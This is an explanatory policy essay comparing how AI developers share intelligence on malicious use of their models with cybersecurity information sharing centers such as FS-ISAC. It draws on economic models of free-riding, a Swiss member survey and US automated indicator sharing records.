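# Sharing Threat Intelligence on Malicious AI Use, Compared with Cybersecurity Information Sharing Centers

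## Threat intelligence, ISACs and AI developers

Threat intelligence is information about who is attacking or abusing a computer system, how they do it and how to recognise them. Companies share it because the same attackers often attack many targets in turn, so a warning from the first victim can protect later ones. In the United States, much of this sharing happens through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). An ISAC is a membership body, usually nonprofit, through which organisations in one sector, such as banking or electricity, exchange warnings. The first opened in 1999.

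AI developers, the companies that build and offer advanced general-purpose AI models, now also hold threat intelligence. They find spies, criminals and propagandists among their users, and they share some of what they learn with the public, one another and governments. Their arrangements for sharing are only a few years old, so ISACs are the obvious precedent. Sharing is largely voluntary in both settings, so how well it works depends heavily on who joins and which members contribute intelligence rather than only receive it.

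### Indicators and methods

The smallest unit of threat intelligence is the indicator, a technical trace that helps others spot an attacker. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), written for the US standards agency NIST, gives the usual examples: the network address of a server that controls infected machines, a suspicious domain name, the subject line of a malicious email, and a file hash. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. It can be used to identify the file because two different files practically never produce the same hash.

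Descriptions of behaviour, which security staff call tactics, techniques and procedures, are a level above indicators. One such description might be that a certain group gets in by sending fake invoices to finance departments, then uses the computer's own administration tools instead of malware. Indicators go out of date quickly, because an attacker can register a new domain in minutes and can change a file's hash by altering a single byte. Habits are harder to change, so intelligence about them stays useful for longer, but someone has to read the description and work out what to look for before a firewall can use it. Johnson and colleagues reserve the term "threat intelligence" for information that analysts have combined and interpreted. The broader sense, which includes raw indicators, is more useful for discussing who shares what.

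Suppose a clerk at a bank opens an invoice attached to an email, and the bank's security team later notices the clerk's computer contacting an unfamiliar server. The team isolates the attachment and records two indicators, the attachment's hash and the server's domain name. It removes anything that identifies customers, marks how widely the information may be shared and sends it to the financial sector's center, FS-ISAC. Analysts there check whether other members have reported the same domain, add what they know about the group behind it and send out an alert, which by FS-ISAC's description covers the threat, its severity and recommended solutions. The indicators also go out as an automated feed that security software can read. When a second bank's systems take in the feed, its mail filter starts rejecting any attachment with that hash, so the invoice never reaches a clerk. Its firewall blocks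 the domain, and its staff search old logs for signs of an earlier attack. Sharing lets "one organization's detection" become "another's prevention", a phrase Johnson and colleagues credit to Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security.

Sharing can fail if the first bank keeps quiet or if the second lacks the staff or software to act on what it receives. Johnson and colleagues also warn that a large volume of shared information can overwhelm a recipient. Companies share more when nobody can trace a report to them, but recipients trust anonymous reports less and cannot tell whether two of them come from two victims or from one.

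### How the centers began

ISACs started as a government request. In *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (22 May 1998), President Bill Clinton told officials to "strongly encourage" the owners of critical infrastructure, such as power, banking, telecommunications and water, to create a private center for exchanging warnings. He left its design to industry and preferred participation to be voluntary. He suggested modeling it on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the public health agency, with technical expertise and good statistics but no role in regulating or policing its members.

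President Clinton first planned a single center for the whole private sector, but by 2001 the plan had become one center per sector (Congressional Research Service, 2001). The financial sector opened the first one. Gregory Baer, an assistant Treasury secretary, told a Senate subcommittee that bankers and officials settled on a center in March 1999, largely because they worried about the Y2K date bug (USIS Washington File, *Excerpts*, 2000). After an "arduous period" of technical and legal negotiation, about a dozen firms and industry utilities opened FS-ISAC on 1 October 1999. Baer called the center an experiment. He said banks had strong reasons to protect themselves but weaker ones to share information, since a company under attack does not want to publicize its trouble or help its competitors avoid the same attack.

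The early centers worked in different ways. Twenty-two financial firms had joined their sector's center by the time of the Congressional Research Service's account, and they paid an outside contractor to run it. Each firm sent the contractor raw data about its network traffic. The contractor searched the data for suspicious behaviour and sent back summaries, without identifying the firms to one another. Telephone companies instead monitored their own networks and discussed suspected break-ins together. The design affects who contributes, because a firm that sends its data automatically doesn't have to decide each time whether to report something, as the telephone companies did.

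The model spread, and the centers coordinate through the National Council of ISACs, which formed in 2003 and now has 28 member organisations. According to the council's *About ISACs*, most centers can issue warnings and take incident reports around the clock.

### Who pays, and for what

ISACs are typically funded by members' fees, federal grants or both, according to *Building a National Cyber Information-Sharing Ecosystem* (Bakis and Wang, 2017), written for MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. FS-ISAC, the financial sector's center, has drawn on both federal money and fees. Four years after it opened, it served only about 80 institutions in a sector of 30,000. The Treasury then bought $2 million of services from it in a one-time contract to rebuild its technology so that it could reach the whole sector. The Treasury Department's *Announcement of the Next Generation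 Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center* (2003) said that officials expected fees to cover all of the center's costs by the end of fiscal year 2005. Basic membership was free, and the paid levels cost $750, $10,000 and $50,000 a year. By 2023, dues depended on a firm's cyber risk, judged by such things as assets and revenue, according to FS-ISAC's *A Global Community Protecting the Global Economy* (2023).

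Paying members get a stream of indicators along with other benefits. FS-ISAC's list includes profiles of attackers, notices of serious software flaws, briefing calls twice a month, a secure chat service, practice exercises and help during an incident. Members in higher tiers get more logins (the top tier has no limit, a low one has ten), and members in some lower tiers pay extra for the automated feeds. The list does not tie any of these benefits to how much a member reports.

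### The Traffic Light Protocol

A bank that reports a break-in wants to know who will hear of it, so sources usually label the information they share. The Traffic Light Protocol is a set of labels that sources use to tell recipients how far they may pass information on. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the standard and released the current version in August 2022. The *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, explains how the labels apply inside a sharing group.

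| Label | Who may have the information | May one ISAC member pass it to another? |
|---|---|---|
| RED | The individual recipients only | No |
| AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's own organisation | Only if the source agrees |
| AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients, where they need to know | No, but the ISAC's management may send it to members if the source gave it to the ISAC |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, though not in public | Yes |
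| CLEAR | Anyone | Yes |

Under AMBER, the center's management is the intermediary between the source and the other members. Recipients of the same item may always discuss it with each other, and a company may use restricted information to protect an outsider as long as it does not disclose the information.

The protocol has no legal force of its own, as CISA notes, but contracts can give it some. FS-ISAC has written its own version into its operating rules, which bind every member. That version, set out in FS-ISAC's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations*, lets a member pass AMBER information to service providers that help protect the member, provided they have a contractual duty of confidentiality. By contrast, under CISA's reading of the standard, a company needs the source's permission before it shows AMBER material to the firm that runs its security. Because the same label can mean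 different things in different groups, a newcomer has to learn each group's rules before it can safely send anything.

### What AI developers see

Network defenders and AI developers can see different stages of the same attack. A defender sees what arrives, such as an email, a malicious file or an odd connection at three in the morning. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can see some of the preparation, because the prompts users type and the model's answers pass through its systems. If someone asks for a convincing invoice email in Polish and then for help with a program that copies saved passwords, the developer can read the two requests together, while the person who receives the email sees only what looks like an invoice.

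The developer also holds account records, which include an email address or phone number, the user's network addresses and, for paying customers, payment records. These help it link accounts, since ten accounts that share one card probably belong to one customer. But the evidence is often weaker than it looks, because attackers give false names, pay with stolen cards and hide their location. Professionals hired to test a company's defences also type many of the same requests as attackers. Prompts can contain a lot of personal information too, so a developer cannot share them as freely as a bank shares a hash.

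The developer usually cannot see the outcome. Once a user copies an email out of the chat window, the developer cannot tell whether it was sent or who opened it, because that happens on the victim's network. But when the user runs a model as an agent that executes commands itself, the commands and their results pass through the developer's systems, so the developer may be able to follow part of the break-in.

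Developers can see even less of the misuse of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. People who run such a model on their own hardware have no account with its developer and send it no prompts, so the developer cannot monitor or ban them. If they rent the model from a hosting company, that company may have some records, but the developer still does not. An attacker who loses an account with one developer can therefore switch to an open-weight model, where no developer can see the activity.

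The two views complement each other, and OpenAI and Microsoft combined them in their 2024 reports on state-linked hackers. A domain name that appears in a prompt may be useful to a bank, which can block it at its firewall. The email address behind a banned account wouldn't help the bank much, but it could help another AI developer, whose service the same person may try next. ISACs already deal with AI-related threats from the defenders' side. IT-ISAC, the technology sector's center, says it has dedicated forums for these threats. It had a stake in that claim, which appears in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, its 2025 statement against founding a separate center for AI.

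AI developers have their own private channel, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-funded nonprofit that large developers founded in 2023. Its members signed a sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers flaws in advanced models, threats to those models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

### Public goods and free-riding

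Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it, as with street lighting. Threat intelligence meets the first condition fairly well, since a hundred banks can block the same domain as easily as one. It meets the second only partly, because an ISAC can exclude non-members but has much less control over members who use shared intelligence without contributing any. Non-members also get some of the benefit, because a company that stops an attack leaves the attacker with fewer ways to reach others.

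Free-riding means benefiting from what others share while contributing little or nothing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (June 2015), ISACs generally cannot prevent it, because a company that joins usually keeps receiving information whether or not it supplies any. A firm that shares information and gets none back may conclude that it is mostly helping its competitors and stop sharing. Informal networks can more easily exclude free-riders. The paper also mentions a food industry ISAC that closed for lack of sharing, but it does not establish that free-riding was the cause. Companies also withheld information because they feared privacy or antitrust lawsuits, a concern Congress addressed in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

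The contribution rate is the share of members that supply information. If 20 of an ISAC's 100 members sent in at least one report last year, its contribution rate for the year was 20%. Membership figures don't show how many members contribute. New York State found that 60% of large banking organisations and 25% of small ones belonged to FS-ISAC, according to the Congressional Research Service, but some of those members may never have reported anything.

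A low reporting rate also does not prove free-riding. When the "Love Bug" email worm reached American companies on 4 May 2000, only a few firms reported it to FS-ISAC. Baer told the Senate that the others were too busy with their own clean-up or assumed that everyone already knew, according to the USIS Washington File. A small bank may have seen nothing worth reporting all year. A count of reports cannot separate these cases from deliberate free-riding, because it does not show what each silent member had seen and could have sent.

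## What economic models predict about sharing and free-riding

To study free-riding, economists write down what a firm gains and loses by sharing, assume that each firm does what is best for itself, and work out how the group would behave. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm could do better by changing only its own choice.

Economic models of security information sharing grew out of older theory about trade associations, which pool information on demand and costs, and research joint ventures, in which companies pool their research money. In *An Economics Perspective on the Sharing of Information Related to Security Breaches*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn used both to examine whether ISACs encourage better security or let each member spend less and rely on the rest. They cited the economist Xavier Vives, who had found very few general principles, if any, in the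 trade-association literature. Whether sharing benefited companies depended on the details of each model. The results of later security models also depend on such details, and two of the best known reach nearly opposite conclusions.

### Lower costs and a reason to withhold

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) sets out the basic model. Two firms each have one set of information to protect, such as customer records, and each loses an amount L if attackers breach it. Firm 1 spends x₁ on security and shares a fraction θ₁ of what it learns from that spending, and firm 2 does likewise. The shared knowledge helps protect the recipient without weakening the sender's security. Each firm chooses the spending that minimises the sum of that spending and its expected loss, which is the probability of a breach times L. It therefore spends until the last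 dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar.

In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of knowledge from the partner protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own spending. If firm 1 would spend x₁* on its own, with sharing it spends x₁* − θ₂x₂ and relies on its partner's knowledge for the remaining θ₂x₂. For example, suppose each firm would spend 100 alone and "sharing" means passing on half.

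| | Firm 2 shares half | Firm 2 shares nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 shares half** | Each spends 67 | Firm 1 spends 100, firm 2 spends 50 |
| **Firm 1 shares nothing** | Firm 1 spends 50, firm 2 spends 100 | Each spends 100 |

Both firms are equally secure in all four cases, and only what they spend changes. When both share, each spends a third less. But firm 1 spends even less if it takes firm 2's information and shares nothing in return.

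Sharing hurts firm 1 only because of how firm 2 reacts. When firm 1 shares, firm 2 cuts its own spending to 67 and so has only 33 worth of knowledge to pass back. When firm 1 shares nothing, firm 2 has to spend the full 100, and firm 1 receives 50. Sharing itself costs nothing in this model. No report leaks, no lawyer has to approve anything, and neither firm gains when the other suffers a breach (Gordon and colleagues excluded that motive on purpose, to look for subtler ones). They conclude that if firms can choose how much to share, the only equilibrium is that neither shares anything. In the table, a firm whose partner shares nothing pays 100 whether it shares or not, so strictly it has no reason to prefer either choice, but even a trivial cost of writing reports would make not sharing the better one.

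When shared knowledge is an imperfect substitute for a firm's own security spending, sharing can raise or lower the firm's security. Gordon and colleagues give a formula for each case. In the first, the probability of a breach is 1/((x + 1)(y + 1)), where x is the firm's own spending and y is the part of its partner's spending that reaches it through sharing. With L = 100, a firm on its own spends 9 and faces a 10% risk. If it receives y = 1, it spends about 6.1 and its risk falls to about 7.1%. In the second, where own spending affects risk differently, receiving y = 1 leads the firm to cut spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its risk rises from 0.185% to 0.194%.

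Whether sharing makes the firm safer depends on what another dollar of security spending would achieve once the firm, with its partner's help, reaches its old level of risk. If that dollar would prevent more than a dollar of expected loss, the firm keeps spending and ends up safer than before. If it would prevent less, the firm stops before that point and ends up less safe. The firm is better off either way, because even when it is less safe, its savings exceed the added expected loss. Its customers may not benefit, since L counts only the firm's own losses.

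Forcing the firms to share doesn't fully solve the problem. Each still ignores the protection that its spending gives the other, so if either spent slightly more, their combined costs would fall. Gordon and colleagues therefore propose charging each member for the losses that other members actually suffer. Each member would also receive a fixed subsidy equal to the losses those members should expect if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount. A firm that withheld a warning would then pay for the losses this caused other members. The scheme works in theory, but it requires a center that can verify every member's losses and knows how spending affects every member's risk, which Gordon and colleagues describe as an extreme case.

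### When members compete for customers

Gal-Or and Ghose (2004), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, built their model around sales and reached a more hopeful result. Two firms sell rival products. They first choose how much to invest in security and what fraction of their security information to share, then set prices. Customers buy more from a firm that invests in security. They also buy more from a firm whose rival shares information, because they have more confidence in a firm that can draw on a competitor's experience. A firm that shares risks losing customers if its report leaks, which Gal-Or and Ghose call a leakage cost.

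In this model, the direct benefit of sharing goes to the rival, while the firm that shares bears the risk of leakage. The sharing firm can still gain because a rival with more customers raises its price, which lets the sharing firm raise its own price without losing as many sales. Up to a point, this gain is larger than the loss from leakage.

The equations become short if the leakage cost depends only on the firm's own sharing and equals ks², where s is the fraction it shares. (This is a simplification of their model.) The best level of sharing is then

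s = b₂λt / (4b₁k)

as long as the result is below 1. Here t is the firm's investment in security, λ is how much customers value the shared information, b₁ is how strongly a firm's own price affects its sales, and b₂ is how strongly its rival's price does. A high b₂ means that the two products are close substitutes. If b₂ is zero, the firms don't compete at all and neither shares anything, since a firm gains nothing from its neighbour's higher price. The more they compete, the more they share.

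Sharing and security investment also reinforce each other. If one firm shares more, its rival sells more at a higher price and so earns more from better security. The rival then invests more, which gives it more knowledge worth sharing. Economists call such choices strategic complements. Similarly, a large firm gains more from investing because the benefit applies to more sales. In the simplest version of Gordon and colleagues' model, however, a firm that receives information cuts its security spending.

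Gal-Or and Ghose acknowledge how much this result depends on their assumptions. A firm's security spending must not draw too many customers away from its rival, and security costs must be mostly fixed. If those costs grow with sales, as they may when a firm pays a contractor based on the firm's size, shared information lowers the rival's cost per sale. The rival can then cut prices, which hurts the firm that shared. When this effect is strong enough, more sharing by one firm leads the other to share less, and free-riding returns.

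Firms in this model share partly because sharing softens price competition. Even so, Gal-Or and Ghose find that total welfare is higher with sharing than without it, and that firms left to themselves share too little. A center that coordinated its members' sharing and investment to maximise their joint profits would get closer to the best level for society, though still below it. This holds only if the members do not also use their meetings to fix prices.

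The Congressional Research Service was more cautious about rivals. It argued that firms with similar products and technology have the most to gain from one another's warnings, but may be less willing to give them because they are also more likely to compete. Both effects are plausible. I would expect Gal-Or and Ghose's to be stronger where customers notice security, and their own example is companies such as Symantec, which sell security software to large corporations and belonged to IT-ISAC. The effect is probably weaker in banking, since I doubt that many people choose a bank because its competitor reports to FS-ISAC.

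### How membership rules affect sharing

Neither model includes ordinary membership fees. Liu, Zafar and Au (2013) studied these fees in *Rethinking FS-ISAC* because several FS-ISAC members, including the payment processor Heartland, had suffered large breaches from familiar kinds of attack. Liu and colleagues suspected that the center's rules gave members little reason to warn each other.

In Liu and colleagues' model, each firm divides a fixed security budget between technology and a membership fee. Information makes technology work better but is useless without it. A virus signature, for example, doesn't help a company that has no antivirus software. Firms lose some reputation when they contribute information. Liu and colleagues then compare three kinds of fee.

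| Fee | What a member receives | Outcome in the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | A fixed fraction of everything in the pool | One firm shares and the other free-rides, or nobody shares |
| Proportional to the firm's assets | A fraction of the pool that grows with its assets | The same, but the firm with more to gain may be the free-rider |
| Proportional to the information requested | As much as it pays for | Nobody shares |

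When membership is free, the firm that gains most relative to the harm to its reputation supplies all the information, and the other firm sees no need to add any. When fees and benefits both rise with assets, a large firm has a reason to share because it has more to lose from an attack. But it is also entitled to more of the pooled information, so a smaller pool is enough to protect it well, and under some conditions it leaves the reporting to a smaller firm.

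The third rule performs worst, although it sounds the fairest. Liu and colleagues assume that the price of the full pool rises in proportion to the amount of information in it. If members double the pool, its price doubles too, so a firm's fee buys the same amount of information as before. Firms therefore gain nothing from a larger pool, and because contributing still costs them something, none of them contribute.

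None of the three rules ties a member's fee to what it contributes. Liu and colleagues think this is probably because a center can't easily compare what a member knows with what it discloses.

Liu and colleagues propose insurance as a way around the measurement problem. Members would pay a premium instead of the fee, and the center would use the money to compensate members that suffered breaches. Every premium would equal the average expected loss across the membership, so a firm could lower its own premium by helping others avoid attacks, and no one would have to count its reports. Small firms might refuse to join, since an average premium would make them pay for the losses of much larger ones. Liu and colleagues would therefore have large firms pay small ones half the difference between what a large and a small firm would expect to lose without insurance.

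Under the proposal by Liu and colleagues, members may share more but protect themselves less, a problem insurers call moral hazard. In a network of 100 insured firms, a firm that prevents a dollar of its own losses saves only about a cent, because the pool would have covered the loss by raising every member's premium slightly. Liu and colleagues note that technology becomes, in effect, 100 times as expensive to the firm that buys it, but they treat this mainly as a step in the algebra and don't pursue the drawback.

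Liu and colleagues also simulated 100 firms over 120 months, with each firm starting at a 10% monthly chance of a breach. Losses under the insurance plan fell over time, though in the first few months they were sometimes higher than without it because premiums used up money for technology. The simulation illustrates the plan but doesn't test it, because Liu and colleagues programmed uninsured firms never to share and shared reports to reduce the risk of later attacks.

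### Cooperation that builds slowly

Asmeret Bier Naugle at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center, instead used system dynamics, a kind of simulation that tracks how several quantities affect one another over time. The organisations in her simulation respond to what cooperation has brought them so far, rather than calculating the best reply to each other's plans.

*Organizational Participation in Cooperative Cyber Security* (Bier 2012, an early version published under her previous name) models two organisations whose security teams do much of the same work. If they cooperate, one team can do a shared task for both. Each organisation keeps revising how much it wants to cooperate. Past benefits and trust make it more willing, and trust grows the longer an agreement lasts. Better security can make it more willing by reducing the risk of an embarrassing disclosure, or less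 willing by making it feel less vulnerable and less in need of help.

When both organisations faced similar threats, their agreement grew slowly for a year and a half, based mainly on a belief that cooperation might be useful. Once the benefits became visible, the agreement strengthened quickly and then levelled off. In a second run, one organisation faced much more intense attacks than the other. The more heavily attacked organisation was eager to cooperate, but its partner had less to gain, and because both had to consent, the agreement stayed weaker. Bier concludes that such programs depend on producing benefits before the participants lose interest.

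The later model adds free-riding. In *Cooperation and Free Riding in Cyber Security Information-Sharing Programs*, Naugle, Silva and Aamir (2017) simulated the decisions of managers and security staff at several organisations. They found that free-riding may make sharing more volatile and less beneficial early on, but that cost savings and the perceived usefulness of the information are likely to make the program succeed later. Gordon and colleagues, by contrast, derived no sharing at all. If the later model is right, a disappointing first few years is weak evidence against a new sharing body. FS-ISAC's slow start fits this model, but a simpler possible explanation is that the center needed better technology.

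### What the models cannot show

A model can show that certain motives are enough to produce free-riding, but not how much free-riding there is. The amount depends on quantities such as the reputational damage from a report or the number of attacks a warning prevents, and the modelers chose values for these for convenience or left them as symbols. In 2003, Gordon and colleagues described the available data as largely anecdotal and asked for rigorous studies of actual ISACs. Gal-Or and Ghose made much the same request. Years later, Naugle wrote in *A cognitive and economic decision theory for examining cyber defense strategies* that the field still had no empirically grounded models of how vulnerable organisations cooperate.

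The models also represent a firm's contribution as a single number. A member that shares "half" of its information in a model could be a bank that automatically sends thousands of file hashes but never reports its own break-ins, even though information about the break-ins may be more valuable to other members. Gal-Or and Ghose also assume that whatever a firm shares is true. They acknowledge that this may be wrong, since the economist Amir Ziv showed in 1993 that trade-association members can profit from misreporting their costs unless something discourages them.

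The models of Gordon and colleagues, Gal-Or and Ghose, and Liu and colleagues also leave out repeated interaction, an omission that matters more for the design of a sharing group. Firms in these models play the game only once, but real members meet every week, and the others may stop helping a firm that takes without giving.

### An illustration with six firms

Suppose that six firms share warnings in rounds, say once a month. In this example, which uses invented numbers, contributing lowers a firm's payoff by c = 3 because of the staff time and risk involved, and adds b = 1 to the payoff of each of the other five. If everyone contributes, each firm receives 5 from the others, for a net gain of G = 5 − 3 = 2 per round. A firm that withholds while the others contribute keeps the full 5. If there were only one round, every firm would withhold and all would gain nothing.

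Now suppose the rounds continue indefinitely. If a firm withholds, the others notice with probability p, and if they notice, all sharing ends permanently. The firm also values future gains less than present ones, according to a discount factor d. With d = 0.9, a gain next round is worth 90% as much as the same gain now.

By withholding once, the firm saves c. It risks losing G in every later round, a stream worth dG/(1 − d) today, and it loses that stream with probability p. Sharing is therefore the better choice when

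dp/(1 − d) ≥ c/G

In this example c/G is 1.5, which gives the following thresholds.

| Chance that others notice withholding (p) | Lowest d at which firms keep sharing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | about 0.86 |

Even fairly impatient firms keep sharing if the others always notice when a firm doesn't share. If the others notice only a quarter of the time, a firm has to value next month's benefits at about 86% of today's to keep sharing. The costs and benefits are the same in every row, so cooperation here depends on whether members can see who contributes.

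Withholding is hard to identify because a silent firm may simply have nothing to report. Suppose members catch a withholding firm half the time but also wrongly accuse an honest one in 10% of rounds. The false accusations raise the threshold from 0.75 to about 0.86, the same increase that halving the chance of detection would cause. Automatic data feeds reduce such mistakes because members can easily see when a firm has switched off its feed. Anonymous reporting makes withholding harder to notice, unless the center knows who sent what and keeps the names from the other members.

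Each firm in a larger group gains more from sharing, but members know less about each other. With 21 firms and the same c and b, each gains 17 per round, and the threshold at p = 0.25 drops to about 0.41. If p fell to 0.05, however, the threshold would be about 0.78, higher than for six firms with p = 0.5. The example also assumes that a twentieth report is worth as much as the first, which overstates the benefit of sharing if many firms see the same attack.

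### Expelling takers and subsidising members

Ending all sharing is drastic, so a real group would more likely expel the offender. Informal networks can do this more easily than ISACs, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out, although some may lack an ISAC's technical capabilities. In the example, a firm that expects expulsion faces the same choice as before, since it would still lose 2 per round. A small circle of security chiefs who know each other probably also has a high p.

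Expulsion can also hurt the firms that remain, though. After one firm leaves the group of six, the other five gain only 4 − 3 = 1 per round, and the lowest d that keeps them sharing rises from 0.60 to 0.75, even if they notice all free-riding. After a second expulsion, the remaining four gain nothing. So small groups can spot free-riders most easily but are hurt most by losing a member, at least if the free-rider might have been persuaded to contribute. A formal center that depends on dues also loses income with each expulsion.

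Congress was moving away from this kind of exclusion for the government's own information. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House and Senate bills of 2015 would have stopped federal agencies from requiring organisations to send information in order to receive it. The bills would not have addressed most of the competitive reasons for withholding information, or the price of full membership in a sharing organisation, which at $10,000 to $100,000 was too high for many small and medium-sized businesses.

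Some senators proposed a tax credit to offset the cost of participating. The first version of their bill, summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Information Sharing Tax Credit Act* (2014), would have made the credit refundable, so a firm could collect it even if it owed no tax. The credit would have covered membership dues, staff time spent on participation, and products and services directly related to sharing information, but not travel. Senators Jerry Moran and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed it again in 2015, and Moran's office promoted it as a way to give small businesses real-time alerts about threats.

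The credit would probably have increased membership more than the contribution rate. A firm could claim its dues without ever filing a report, so a free-rider would have received other members' reports for less money. The money for staff and tools would have lowered the expense of contributing, but not the risk of leaks and lost reputation. In the six-firm example, a payment of more than 3 for each contribution would make sharing worthwhile even in a single round, while a payment for membership would not affect the decision to contribute. Gordon and colleagues had suggested subsidies based on how much a member shares, with audits to check its reports. Congress did not get far enough to debate this difference. ProPublica's *S.1023* (2015) lists the second bill's introduction, on 21 April 2015, as its latest major action.

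## Surveys and records of who contributes to cybersecurity sharing

An organisation can join a sharing group, contribute to it or use what it distributes without doing the other two. A county can accept a free membership and never log in. A hospital can block the domains on a public list without telling the people who compile it. A security company can supply thousands of indicators it collected for its own customers and use nothing the group distributes. Joining is the easiest to count, because groups keep membership lists. Researchers can trace contributions through a platform's logs if the operator keeps the logs and gives them access. Use mostly happens inside the recipient's own network, where outsiders can't see it.

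### What members of a Swiss center reported

Few researchers have managed to survey people who exchange confidential security information. *To share or not to share* (Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues, 2019) surveyed members of MELANI-net, the closed user group of Switzerland's national ISAC. Its 424 members were senior security managers at critical infrastructure companies and public bodies. All had passed background checks, and none were required to share. When a member posted a threat on the internal message board, interested members replied with a short comment. They then exchanged the details only in person, over lunch or at a small conference.

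The center's deputy head emailed the questionnaire to every member in October 2017, and 262 (62%) had answered by 1 December. Mermoud and colleagues measured the "frequency" of sharing by asking members how strongly they agreed with five statements, such as "I frequently share my information security knowledge with MELANI". They measured its "intensity" by asking how often members commented on other people's posts when they had the chance, from never to every time. They then tested whether various beliefs were associated with more sharing.

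| What the member believes | Volunteers information | Comments on others' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues will help me in return | More | More |
| Sharing will bring me more pay or job security | More | No clear link |
| My colleagues' security knowledge is reliable and useful | More | No clear link |
| Sharing helps protect my organisation | No clear link | More |
| Sharing takes too much time and effort | Less | Less |
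| Sharing improves my reputation among members | No clear link | No clear link |

Members who expected help in return reported more sharing of both kinds, which fits the idea that repeated contact keeps people cooperating. But the sharing may cause the expectation, because managers who share a lot and get good answers to their own requests learn to expect them. A single survey can't separate these explanations.

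The survey measured trust more narrowly than discussions of sharing usually define it. The scale covered whether colleagues' knowledge was reliable, effective and useful. Mermoud and colleagues had also asked whether colleagues would take advantage of shared information, but they dropped that question because the answers didn't fit the rest of the scale. Their result is therefore about the value members expect to receive, and it provides little evidence about the fear of leaks, which is so important in the economic models. Mermoud's doctoral thesis, *Three Articles on the Behavioral Economics of Security Information Sharing* (2019), which includes the survey, treats expected value as an incentive of its own. The questionnaire had no separate scale for expected value, and the questions about trust and about protecting the organisation come closest to measuring it.

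Trust also seemed to replace some motives for sharing more than others. Expecting pay or promotion was less strongly linked to sharing among members who thought their colleagues' information was useful. The link with expecting help in return was about as strong whether or not members trusted the information. So good information probably won't keep people contributing to a center if nobody answers their questions.

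The time and effort that sharing takes were most clearly linked to commenting. Members who found sharing laborious commented noticeably less. To an outsider, members who stay silent for lack of time look the same as free-riders. Length of membership made no significant difference. This does not support the assumption in Bier's simulation that cooperation grows as an agreement ages, although the survey compared individuals at one moment and did not follow them over time.

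Managers reported all of these figures about themselves. "Frequently" may mean once a week to one person and twice a year to another, and people who volunteered for a sharing group may not like to admit that they rarely share. The 162 members who didn't answer may well have been less active than those who did. Mermoud and colleagues kept the answers anonymous, which probably made them more honest but also meant that nobody could check them against the message board.

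In the survey, members reported how often they commented out of all the chances they had, which a log doesn't show because it records only the comments. But the survey had no equivalent question about attacks that members had seen and never posted, which would have come closer to measuring free-riding.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

The longest public record of participation comes from a US government program, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). CISA launched it in March 2016 to exchange indicators in a format that security software can read. Participants send indicators to CISA, which removes unrelated personal information and shares the indicators with all other participants. The service is free and open to companies, federal agencies, state and local governments, ISACs and foreign partners, and participants can receive indicators without contributing any.

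At first, almost no participants in CISA's sharing program contributed to it. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG) audits the program every two years, and its 2020 report, *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act*, found that 2 of 188 participants sent CISA any indicators in 2017 and 9 of 252 did in 2018.

The auditors pointed to practical problems rather than selfishness. Nobody at CISA worked on the program full time in 2017 or 2018, and its manager spent half her time on it in the first year and a fifth in the second. Some participants had incompatible file formats, and others asked for training in how to use the indicators and send back their own. The same kinds of problems were associated with less sharing in Switzerland.

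DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) reports the participants and the volume of shared material for each year. The totals include indicators and some defensive measures, such as rules for blocking an attack.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
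| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Between 2020 and 2022 the program lost more than half its participants, and the volume of indicators shared through it fell by 93%. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* describes the inspector general's 2024 audit of those years. The auditors blamed the loss of participants partly on CISA's lack of a plan to recruit and keep contributors. CISA had stopped promoting the program in May 2022, and the auditors never learned why. The volume fell largely because one federal agency stopped sending indicators over "unspecified security concerns" about moving them from its system into AIS.

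The loss of participants and the drop in volume appear to have been separate events. In 2021 half the participants left, but the volume fell by less than a fifth. In 2022 a net 15 more left, and the volume fell by 92% because the agency that withdrew had been supplying about 9 million items. The pause in promotion can't explain most of the loss of participants, since 154 of the 169 departures had happened by the 2021 count, before the pause began.

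The recovery in 2024 also came from a single participant, a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March and supplied 89% of everything in the collection open to all participants. DHS OIG warned CISA about relying so heavily on one partner. But the platform passes on data from its own customers, so this one recorded contributor may represent hundreds of companies. Contribution rates can be misleadingly low when members send their data through an intermediary.

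Even the basic counts are uncertain. DHS OIG (2022) could not trace the 2019 and 2020 totals back to their source because CISA's documents were incomplete and contradicted one another. CISA's staff could not search the database themselves and had to ask a contractor. The 93% fall uses one of those unverified totals as its baseline. A drop that large is unlikely to be an accounting error, especially since the auditors identified the agency that caused it, but the exact percentage is less reliable than it seems.

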